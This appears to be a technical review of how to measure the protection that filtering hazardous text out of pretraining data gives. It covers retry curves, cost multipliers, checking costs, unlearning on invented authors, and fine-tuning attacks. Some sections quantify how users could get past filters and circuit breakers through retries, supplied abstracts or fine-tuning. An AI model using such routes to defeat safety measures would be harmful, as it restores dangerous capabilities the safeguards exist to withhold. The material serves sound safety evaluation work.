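One model's curve may lie above another's because the first model solves more tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them in a larger share of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.

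Newer models had greater reach than older ones on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The fitted trend implies that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking challenges, but about four fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency is harder to compare than reach or reliability because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. The team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve and found much the same pattern.

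The same measures would help describe a filter's effects. A filter might reduce reliability, so that the user needs more attempts, or reduce efficiency, so that each attempt takes more tokens, time or money. It might also put a task out of reach on any budget, but the study's definition of reach is too coarse to establish this. Even with ten runs, a task that a model solves one time in twenty has a 91 percent chance of counting as out of reach, though a user could solve it with a few dozen retries.

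### One long run or many short ones

A user can use more tokens in series, by letting one run continue for longer, or in parallel, by starting several independent runs at once. A model writes each token after reading the ones before it, so a run with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as long. Parallel runs don't wait for each other, so with enough processors, 100 one-hour attempts all finish in little more than an hour, though they use 100 times as many tokens as one attempt.

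Running attempts at the same time is faster but uses more tokens on average, because someone who makes them one by one can stop at the first success. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A user who starts all 299 together pays for all of them, while a user who makes them in turn, up to the same limit, pays for 95 on average. If each attempt takes an hour, the first user finishes in about an hour and the second in about four days on average, using about a third of the tokens.

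Limits on running time are therefore a poor guide to what a well-equipped user could do. The same limit also allows more tokens on a faster machine or service. Terminal-Bench's official limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, which McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs to be equivalent to about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens.

To compare one long run with several shorter ones, the team held the total budget fixed, divided it among one, two, five or ten runs, and calculated pass@k. When the total budget equaled the benchmark's cap, splitting it among ten runs instead of using it all on one raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66 to 72 percent on Terminal-Bench. The rate rose by about 3 percentage points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

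Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if each run is still long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. The same happened at 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. Three of them did better on FrontierMath with a single run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million.

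The largest gain from splitting, from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, is somewhat suspect. A language model marked the answers on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and the differences between its marks and the consensus of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. This measure keeps the best of ten runs, and the best of ten noisy marks tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally often in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since its marker accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

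### Telling the model whether it was right

Letting the model submit several answers within one run also raised success rates, and on some benchmarks the gain depended heavily on whether a program told the model if each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25.2 points between the first answer and the last with this feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

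A model that is told its answer is wrong can rule that answer out and keep searching. Reaching nine tenths of the gain took 12 or 13 answers on Humanity's Last Exam and three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. The team had left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with feedback could try each option in turn.

A curve with feedback describes a user who can already check answers. McFadyen and colleagues consider this realistic when something outside the model can do the checking, such as a computer that runs the code or verifies the proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. The curve without feedback better fits a user who can't check answers.

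### The cost of checking

In the study a program gave the verdicts almost for free. Where checking costs money, the full bill is

total = attempts × (generation + check)

where generation is the cost of producing one answer and check is the cost of testing it. Suppose that 1 percent of answers are right, so that the first right one takes 100 attempts on average, and that each costs 10 cents to produce. If checking is free, the expected bill is $10. If each check costs $1,000, it is 100 × $1,000.10, or about $100,000, and the model accounts for only $10 of that.

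Expensive checks also change how much protection a filter gives. The next table uses invented numbers for an unfiltered model and two filtered ones. Both filtered models need ten times as many tokens per right answer as the unfiltered model. The first is right one tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while the second is right as often as the unfiltered model but uses ten times as many tokens per attempt.

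| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Generation cost per attempt | Expected bill, free checks | Expected bill, $1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 10% | $0.10 | $1 | $10,001 |
| Filtered, right less often | 1% | $0.10 | $10 | $100,010 |
| Filtered, longer attempts | 10% | $1.00 | $10 | $10,010 |

Both filters multiply the bill by ten when checks are free. When checks are expensive, the first filter still does, but the second raises the bill by less than 0.1%. A multiplier measured in tokens can therefore greatly overstate a filter's protection if the filtered model reaches the same success rate by reasoning for longer.

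Users have the same incentive to have the model reason longer when checking results is expensive. Suppose $50 of extra reasoning per attempt raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. If each attempt costs $1,000 to check, the expected total cost falls from about $100,000 to about $52,500. If checks are free, retrying without the extra reasoning costs $10, compared with about $2,500 with it.

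A cheap first check can save even more money. If a screening program costs $1 per answer, passes every right answer and lets through 5 percent of the wrong ones, only about six of 100 answers go on to the $1,000 check, and the expected bill falls to about $6,100. But screening requires knowledge of the subject, which a filtered model may lack when it screens its own answers, while an unfiltered model might do it well.

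All this matters most when only an experiment can show whether an answer is right, as is often the case in chemistry and biology. The user then pays for materials, equipment and skilled work to test every wrong answer that gets past the screening. If each experiment takes a week, running 100 one after another takes almost two years, although a model could write the 100 answers in parallel within an hour. Running the experiments in parallel requires more equipment and more trained people, which are harder to obtain than rented processors.

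### From tokens to money

AI companies charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable GPT-6.2 model. Input that the service had recently processed and kept in a cache cost $0.40 per million tokens.

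The cached price matters because a program that runs a model with tools usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro take about 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 per turn. They limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per turn, so most of the total must be text that the model read, much of it repeatedly.

The price of 10 million tokens therefore depends on how many the model writes, how many it reads and how many of those it reads from a cache. If the model writes all of them, they cost $400 at the November prices. If it writes 100,000 and reads the rest without a cache, they cost about $83. If 9.5 million of the tokens it reads come from the cache, the cost falls to about $11, excluding the charge for storing text there. AISI's spending limits for the earlier hacking tests agree with the low end of this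 range, at $60 for up to 50 million tokens and about $80 for up to 100 million, or roughly $1 per million.

Paying more can also shorten a single long run. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* (2026) lists half the standard price for work that can wait in a batch, twice the standard price for a fast mode, and three times the standard price for a still faster mode, which will rise to six times in March 2027. An open-weight model has no single price list like this, because users can run it on their own or rented processors.

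Published evaluations seldom give enough information for readers to work out what the results cost. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their seven benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

### Falling prices

Any figure in dollars soon goes out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a set of difficult science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents per question.

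If prices fall 13-fold a year, a cost that has risen M-fold takes ln(M)/ln(13) years to return to its original level. For a hundredfold increase, this is 4.61/2.56, or about 1.8 years. Suppose a result costs $100 with an unfiltered model and $10,000 with a filtered one. After 1.8 years, the costs are about $1 and $100. The filtered model still costs 100 times as much, but a person with $500 to spend can now afford to use it, which was not possible at the start.

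Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a similar point in reply to Ord. Users pay for inference each time they use a model, but the price of a given level of ability drops quickly, so the burden may not last.

The 1.8-year estimate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, falling prices take about three years to cancel a hundredfold increase. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. At those rates, it would take 1.4 and 3.9 years respectively.

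These rates also apply only to people who switch to whichever model is cheapest at the time. Someone who keeps using the same filtered model benefits only from cheaper computing and better software for running it. Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If this is a ratio of logarithmic rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and that would take nearly 11 years to cancel a hundredfold increase in cost. A user who wants the faster fall in price has to move to a newer model, and the protection then depends on whether that model's developer also filtered its data.

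Cheaper inference also doesn't make experiments cheaper. In the example with $1,000 checks, if token prices fell a hundredfold, the $100,000 bill would fall by about $10.

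## How are the curves of two models compared?

Researchers can plot success rate against budget for a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, then measure the gap between the two curves vertically or horizontally. The vertical gap is the difference in success rate at the same budget. The horizontal gap, or cost multiplier, is the ratio of the budgets needed to reach the same success rate.

People who test optimisation programs face the same choice. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO* for the horizontal gap, because only a ratio of budgets can show that one program is ten times faster than another. The programs they test search for the lowest value of a function, and nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to halve that value. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) points out that the vertical gap is always well defined, since every real budget is limited, whereas a horizontal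 comparison needs a rule for runs that never reach the target.

Success rates are easier to interpret than function values, so the vertical gap is more useful here than one would expect from Hansen and colleagues' argument. A gap of 20 percentage points at 100 attempts means that a user who makes 100 attempts per task solves 20 fewer tasks in every hundred with the lower-scoring model. It doesn't show how many more attempts that user would need to make up the difference.

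### From one task to many

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p_u for the unfiltered twin and p_f for the filtered model. To succeed at least once with probability s, a user needs ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − p) attempts. Dividing the filtered model's number by the twin's removes s:

M = ln(1 − p_u) / ln(1 − p_f)

On a single task, the multiplier M is the same at every success level. When both probabilities are small, M is close to p_u/p_f. For example, M is 10.5 when p_u is 10 percent and p_f is 1 percent, but it rises to 24 when they are 90 percent and 9 percent, although their ratio is still ten.

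This counts attempts, which is misleading if one model's attempts are longer. Hansen and colleagues calculate the cost of restarting a program until it succeeds, and on average this comes to

expected cost = average cost of a success + [(1 − p)/p] × average cost of a failure

If successes take 1 million tokens and failures run to a 5-million-token limit, a twin that succeeds half the time uses 6 million tokens per success. A filtered model that succeeds one time in five needs 21 million, so the multiplier is 3.5 in tokens and 2.5 in attempts. The token multiplier also depends on when the tester stops a failing run. With a limit of 2 million tokens and the same successes, it would be 3.

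On a set of tasks, the multiplier usually changes with the success level. Suppose the twin solves every task with probability 0.2 per attempt, and the filter leaves that probability unchanged on half of the tasks and lowers it to 0.002 on the other half. The table allows fractions of an attempt.

| Success level | Attempts, unfiltered | Attempts, filtered | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
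| 50% | 3.1 | 15.6 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 458 | 63 |
| 95% | 13.4 | 1,150 | 86 |

The multiplier is 1 on each untouched task and about 111 on each affected task. At low success levels, most of the successes come from untouched tasks, so the filter looks weak. To reach 80 percent success, the user has to solve many of the affected tasks, and the overall multiplier rises steeply. For someone who needs one particular result, the multiplier is either 1 or about 111, depending on the task.

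*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) works out when such a gap stays constant for S-shaped logistic curves on a logarithmic axis. Its curves plot how performance falls as a model has to keep track of more items, but the algebra carries over. If k50 is the budget at which a model reaches 50 percent and β is the steepness of its curve, then

ln M = ln(k50_f / k50_u) + (1/β_f − 1/β_u) × ln[s/(1 − s)]

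The second term is zero at every success level only if the two curves are equally steep. With a steepness of 1 for the twin and 0.5 for the filtered model, a multiplier of 10 at 50 percent success becomes 2.5 at 20 percent and 40 at 80 percent. Reports of a multiplier therefore need to include the success level.

### Curves that cross and curves that never meet

A filtered model could outperform its twin at small budgets. Developers often replace the removed documents with other scientific text, which might help on some tasks. Suppose the twin succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt on every task, and the filtered model with probability 0.3 on half of them and 0.001 on the rest. The filtered model has a higher average success rate than its twin with up to five attempts per task, but a lower one with six or more. It therefore needs fewer attempts than its twin to reach a low success rate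 and far more to reach a high one.

Similar crossings often occur after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards right answers. The trained model does better than the original on a single attempt but worse when both make many attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse on one group of tasks with tools, where the trained model was slightly behind at one attempt and 4 points ahead at 64.

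*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) both prove a limit on how often two pass@k curves can cross. The limit comes from comparing, at every probability p, the share of tasks that each model solves with probability p or less per attempt. The curves cross no more often than the model with the larger share changes as p goes from 0 to 1. Liu adds that the curves can cross at most once if the same tasks are harder for both models, but this condition isn't quite enough. A change that helps on the easiest and hardest tasks and hurts on the middle ones can preserve the order of difficulty, and the limit is then two. Yang's safer condition is that one model does better on every task easier than a single break-even difficulty, and the other does better on every harder task.

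Many apparent crossings are noise. Yang counts a crossing as real only if the data show that a model leads early and falls behind later, using error bands that hold for all budgets at once. Of nine published models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The two curves may also never reach the same level within the test. If the twin reaches a success level after 10 attempts and the filtered model hasn't reached it after 1,000, the multiplier is more than 100. Like other censored results, this one doesn't show whether the filtered model would have reached that level after 1,001 attempts or its curve had levelled off for good. If the curve had levelled off, no finite multiplier exists for success levels above the plateau.

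### A worked example with invented authors

Reisizadeh and colleagues published a pair of curves detailed enough to show all this. They were studying unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. Their measure, leak@k, extends pass@k to answers that can be partly right. A grader gives each answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the target information it reveals, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k independent answers:

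leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

If the grader gives only 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k.

The team used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Pretraining data from before TOFU was created could not have contained these authors, so researchers can control which models have been trained on the facts. The exposed model is a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on all 200 authors. The never-exposed model starts from the same base. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes fine-tuning it on only the authors it is allowed to know, here 180 of them. The test has 400 questions about the other 20. For each question, the team sampled 200 answers, and a separate model scored each answer 1 if it implied the reference answer and 0 if it did not.

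The two columns of scores below come from the study. The gaps and multipliers do not appear there and are calculations from those scores.

| Attempts | Exposed | Never exposed | Vertical gap (points) | Attempts the never-exposed model needs to match | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.169 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.236 | 17.1 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.308 | 21.9 | 40 | 10 |
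| 8 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 25.5 | over 128 | over 16 |
| 16 | 0.723 | 0.447 | 27.6 | over 128 | over 8 |
| 32 | 0.791 | 0.508 | 28.3 | over 128 | over 4 |
| 64 | 0.844 | 0.565 | 27.9 | over 128 | over 2 |
| 128 | 0.886 | 0.622 | 26.4 | over 128 | over 1 |

The calculation assumes that, between neighbouring points, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. For example, the exposed model scores 0.288 on its first attempt. That is 72 percent of the way from the never-exposed model's 0.236 at two attempts to its 0.308 at four, so the never-exposed model needs about 2 × 2^0.72, or 3.3, attempts to match it. The highest score that both models reach is 0.622. The exposed model reaches it after about 7.4 attempts and the never-exposed model after 128, which gives a multiplier of about 17.

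The multiplier grows from 3 to 17 over the range where it can be measured, so the slight narrowing of the vertical gap after its peak at 32 attempts does not mean that the protection has begun to wear off. Beyond that range, the lower bounds shrink from 16 to 1 only because both models stopped at 128 attempts. To get useful bounds at high success levels, a tester has to give the filtered model many more attempts than the twin. For example, showing a hundredfold multiplier at a level that the twin reaches in 10 attempts takes 1,000 attempts per task with the filtered model.

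Reisizadeh and colleagues also fitted a power law to each curve. Extended far beyond the data, the fit for the never-exposed model implies that this model would need about 370,000 attempts to reach 0.886, nearly 3,000 times as many as the exposed model. A small error in the fitted exponent would change this estimate greatly, so the measured result remains "more than 1".

The factor separating two models also depends on which model's attempts are the starting point. An earlier measure, the compute-equivalent gain, expressed an improvement to a model as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that, if the gain varies with scale, this can differ from the computation the improvement would save. A similar difference appears here. The never-exposed model needs ten times as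 many attempts to match four by the exposed model, but four attempts by the never-exposed model match about 1.1 by the exposed one, a factor of 3.6.

### Why a model that never saw the facts scores at all

The never-exposed model correctly answered 17 percent of the questions about these authors on a single attempt and 62 percent within 128 attempts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, also found that a never-exposed model gave some correct information, using a larger Llama model with 8 billion weights. On direct questions about the 20 authors, the never-exposed model gave target information in 23.75 percent of cases and the exposed model in 98.25 percent. On indirect questions, which leave out the author's name, the figures were 3.6 and 15.6 percent.

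Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the authors a model has studied and the ones it hasn't. For example, when asked whether an author of inspirational romances had tried other genres, the never-exposed model correctly answered historical fiction. It also correctly said that another author's works had never been adapted for the screen, as is true of most authors. Some questions have so few plausible answers that repeated guessing soon finds the right one. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) suggests that TOFU may leak information because GPT-4 generated it, which would make even a never-exposed model an imperfect standard.

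The score also depends partly on how answers are graded. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, an answer named fantasy where the correct genre was historical fiction. It scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of shared words because the rest of the sentence matched, while the entailment grader they used for TOFU correctly gave it 0. Kim and colleagues told their grader, GPT-4o, to ignore anything a model could plausibly guess, but it still counted the answer about screen adaptations as a leak.

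The way a program picks tokens also changes the score. When it always took the most probable token, the never-exposed model scored 8.3 percent and the exposed model scored 34.3 percent. With ordinary sampling, they scored 16.8 and 30.8 percent. The ratio between their scores therefore fell from about 4 to less than 2, though neither model had changed.

The score that a model can get without the knowledge is called the guessing floor. To subtract it, suppose that a model gets a question right either through knowledge, with probability K, or otherwise through a guess, with probability g. Its total success rate is s = K + (1 − K)g, and therefore

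K = (s − g) / (1 − g)

The tester has to measure g separately for each number of attempts, since on TOFU g rises from 0.17 to 0.62 as attempts increase. The correction also assumes that knowledge and lucky guesses are unrelated, which is doubtful if the easiest questions to guess are also the easiest to learn.

The never-exposed model can serve as the floor for a third model that saw the facts and then underwent unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an unlearning method called NPO, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers. By the raw scores, the NPO model needs 1.9 attempts to match the exposed model's first attempt and about 12 to match its fourth. With the floor subtracted, it needs 6.6 and about 106, so the multipliers rise from 1.9 and 3.1 to 6.6 and 27. The raw scores hid most of the effect because they included guesses that both models could make. Another method, BLUR-NPO,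 scored below the floor at every number of attempts, which gives a negative K, probably because it suppressed good guesses along with knowledge.

Subtracting the floor from the never-exposed model's own curve leaves nothing. Its multipliers of 3 to 17 measure how quickly guessing matches the results of knowledge, and the multiplier for recovering the knowledge itself is infinite or undefined. The raw multiplier is the relevant one for a user who can recognise the right answer, because a lucky guess is then as useful as knowledge.

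A pretrained filtered model may still hold traces of the removed subject, so a tester can't assume it scores as low as a model with no knowledge of that subject. One option is to ask both models about newly invented facts of the same kind. *Forget What Comes Next* describes a cleaner check, in which researchers plant random noise in the training data. Statistical theory gives the distribution of scores for a model that never saw the noise, so they don't need such a model for comparison.

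### What must match in the twins

The twins need the same architecture, the same number of training tokens and comparable replacement data, because a filter that removes biology papers and fills the space with ordinary web pages produces a model that is worse at science in general. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the last 50 billion tokens of training with others that contained the suspicious keywords but that their classifier had judged harmless. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

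Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, must also match. Yang trained several versions of one small mathematics model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout. If a filtered model and its twin differed in this way, their curves could cross for reasons unrelated to the filter.

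Even the same procedure can affect individual tasks very differently. In another of Yang's comparisons, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this complication by leaving out instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, but this made their models less like the ones people use.

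An equal token limit can also be unfair. Yang compared a trained version of a small reasoning model with the original on 1,000 problems. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the program cut off 31 percent of the original's answers and 12 percent of the trained version's, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. The curves did not cross. With 32,000 tokens, it cut off 5.6 percent and 0.4 percent, and the data supported a crossing. If a filtered model has to reason for longer because it remembers less, a tight limit will cut it off more often than its unfiltered twin and exaggerate the protection that filtering provides.

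The TOFU models have the same architecture and pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning data, so comparing them only approximates the effect of filtering pretraining data. The exposed model was also fine-tuned on about a ninth more data.

### Putting an interval on the multiplier

A multiplier estimated from a few hundred questions is uncertain, especially where the filtered model's curve is flat. On TOFU, the never-exposed model's score rises by only about 0.06 or 0.07 with each doubling of attempts, so an error of 0.02 in the score changes the multiplier by more than 20 percent. Reisizadeh and colleagues report the exposed model's first-attempt score as 0.288 in one place and 0.308 in another, under the same sampling settings. The multiplier at the first attempt is 3.3 with the first figure and 4.0 with the second.

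They also repeated the whole measurement 25 times for one model with fresh random samples. The standard deviation of the score was 0.001 at one attempt and 0.007 at 128 attempts. This reflects only the variation from sampling answers to a fixed set of questions. A different set of 400 questions could easily move a score near 0.6 by about 0.02, even if the questions were independent.

Bootstrapping can estimate this larger uncertainty. From a list of m tasks, a program draws m at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' results for each task together, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. It then recalculates the two curves and reads off the multiplier at the chosen success level. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the multipliers form the interval. On TOFU, the program should draw whole authors instead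 of single questions, since the 20 questions about one author aren't independent. That leaves only 20 authors to draw from, so the interval would probably be wide.

Yang's method for comparing curves follows the same principle, giving each task one random weight that applies at every budget. The analysis also shows how to divide a fixed number of answers between problems and attempts. With about a million answers in total, giving each model 128 attempts at each of 4,000 problems gave an 88 percent chance of detecting that one model falls behind, while 512 attempts at each of 1,000 problems gave 49 percent. More attempts reduce only the noise within each problem, while more problems also average out the differences between them. A tester still needs enough attempts per task to reach the success level in question, which may be the larger requirement when the filter is strong.

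In some of the redrawn samples, the filtered model may never reach the chosen level. The program should record the multipliers for those samples as censored, meaning larger than any it could measure. If more than 2.5 percent of the samples are censored, the interval has no upper end, and the tester can report only "at least X times", where X is the lower end. Yang reports such open intervals for the number of attempts at which one model first falls behind another, including one that starts at 34 attempts.

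## What have comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models found?

No published study appears to plot success against retries or inference tokens for both a model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous text and an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Researchers have instead compared such pairs on single attempts at test questions, on how well they predict text about the removed subject, and on how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered one. Nearly all the resource figures in these studies therefore cover training, not the extra inference a filtered model would need.

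### Scores on a single attempt

O'Brien and colleagues found the clearest effect of filtering with a cloze test, which scores each of the four possible answers separately. A program places each answer after the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, corrects for its length, and picks the most probable one. Because the answers never appear together, the model can't compare them and rule out the odd ones. On 1,076 such questions, filtered models with 6.9 billion weights did about as well as random choice.

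The filter also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but slightly less than circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful text. An attack that altered the models' internal signals raised the filtered models' scores on these questions but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple choice from the attack.

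The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of hazardous biology. The team trained its models only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, where always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. Filtering can't remove knowledge that a model wouldn't have acquired anyway, so these scores are weak evidence of how far it would set back a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller fall, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, but they summarise it as a 33 percent reduction. They compare only the parts of the scores above the 25 percent that random guessing would earn:

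(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was one third smaller than its unfiltered twin's. Each score has a reported margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, a 95 percent interval for this reduction runs from about 22 to 44 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that caused no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier can make a worse filter. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second step after one that needed less. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team had measured accuracy on synthetic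 documents, and suspects that these differ too much from real pretraining documents.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data. With token-level filtering, their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, which a language model graded. For correctness, the filtered model scored about a tenth as high as its unfiltered counterpart. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Removing whole documents reduced medical performance less than removing individual tokens.

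All these scores measure the vertical gap at one attempt and don't show whether ten attempts would close it.

### When the prompt contains the missing text

For their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject. They asked for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

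The filtered models almost matched the unfiltered one on this test, so once the user has found the right abstract, they need about as much inference, time and retrying as the unfiltered model to answer such questions. This is partly because the team designed questions that take careful reading and little biology. The result could be different for a task that requires the user to combine one paper with background from ten other removed papers.

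Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, impaired the models' use of the abstracts. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. A filtered model's ability to use information it is given may even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter its model and then let only trusted users connect it to a database of the removed knowledge.

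### What the 7,000-fold figure compares

Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown is a ratio of pretraining computation. It starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, a program takes −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average over all tokens. The researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical papers against the computation used to train them. From this line they read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do as badly as the filtered one. The slowdown is

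slowdown = C / C_match

where C is the computation that went into the filtered model and C_match is the computation for the unfiltered model with the same loss. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token-level filtering and about 30 with document-level filtering.

These ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation and the exponent is chosen only for illustration. Cutting computation 7,000-fold then raises loss by 56 percent, and cutting it 30-fold raises loss by 19 percent.

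The larger figure also seems to involve some extrapolation. In the kind of training that Rathi and Radford used, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model, with 61 million weights, took about 870 times less computation than their largest. To get a figure of 7,000 times, they would have had to extend the line well below their smallest model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio, but inverted. It measures the fraction of the unfiltered twin's training run that the twin needed to reach the filtered model's final loss. One experiment removed certain topics from a collection of children's stories. A model that had never seen the stories about deadlines predicted them as well as its twin did 65 percent of the way through training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Most words in these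 stories also occur in other stories, so the filtered model could learn them there. The ratio therefore depends on how distinctive the removed text is as well as on how well the filter works.

The effect of filtering also depends heavily on the documents the filter misses. In a test on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, and the filter let the unlabelled half through. The filtered models, which had 800 million weights, finished only slightly behind their unfiltered twin, with the loss it had reached 85 percent of the way through training.

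Both teams found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but trained each size of 2 billion or more only once. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, and that larger models also learn more that is specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't learn from the text that remains.

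### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps, making two passes over about 150 million tokens of papers on the removed subject, for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models were still behind their unfiltered twin at the end, so that total is only a lower bound on the training needed to catch up. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

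The researchers nevertheless write that, in absolute terms, this much fine-tuning is "not a very large amount". They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and that a lack of good data is a more likely obstacle.

The reported 17 hours on two processors similar to Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, probably cover all four of O'Brien and colleagues' runs, two of which updated only a small set of added weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one full run needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs per hour, so one H100 would need between 10 and 11 hours for the run. They also treat the 17 hours as covering all four runs when they put one run at about $50.

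Glarou and Jaggi report far smaller numbers. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights on the rest. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, until its loss on unseen PubMed text matched that of its unfiltered twin. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens.

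Glarou and Jaggi trained other models with both the filter and active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on removed medical documents, which made the text of those documents less probable. The largest of these models needed 2.09 million tokens to match the twin, about 20 times as many as with the filter alone. They call both token counts small in absolute terms.

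The table lists these results alongside O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The last two columns are calculated from the reported token counts and model sizes, with the same assumptions about processor speed.

| Removed subject | Weights | Standard for recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology bordering on hazardous | 6.9 billion | Twin's score on questions | over 305 million | over 0.055% | over 10 hours |
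| Medicine, filter only | 1.03 billion | Twin's loss on PubMed text | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2 seconds |
| Medicine, filter and suppression | 1.03 billion | Twin's loss on PubMed text | 2.09 million | 0.01% | 39 seconds |

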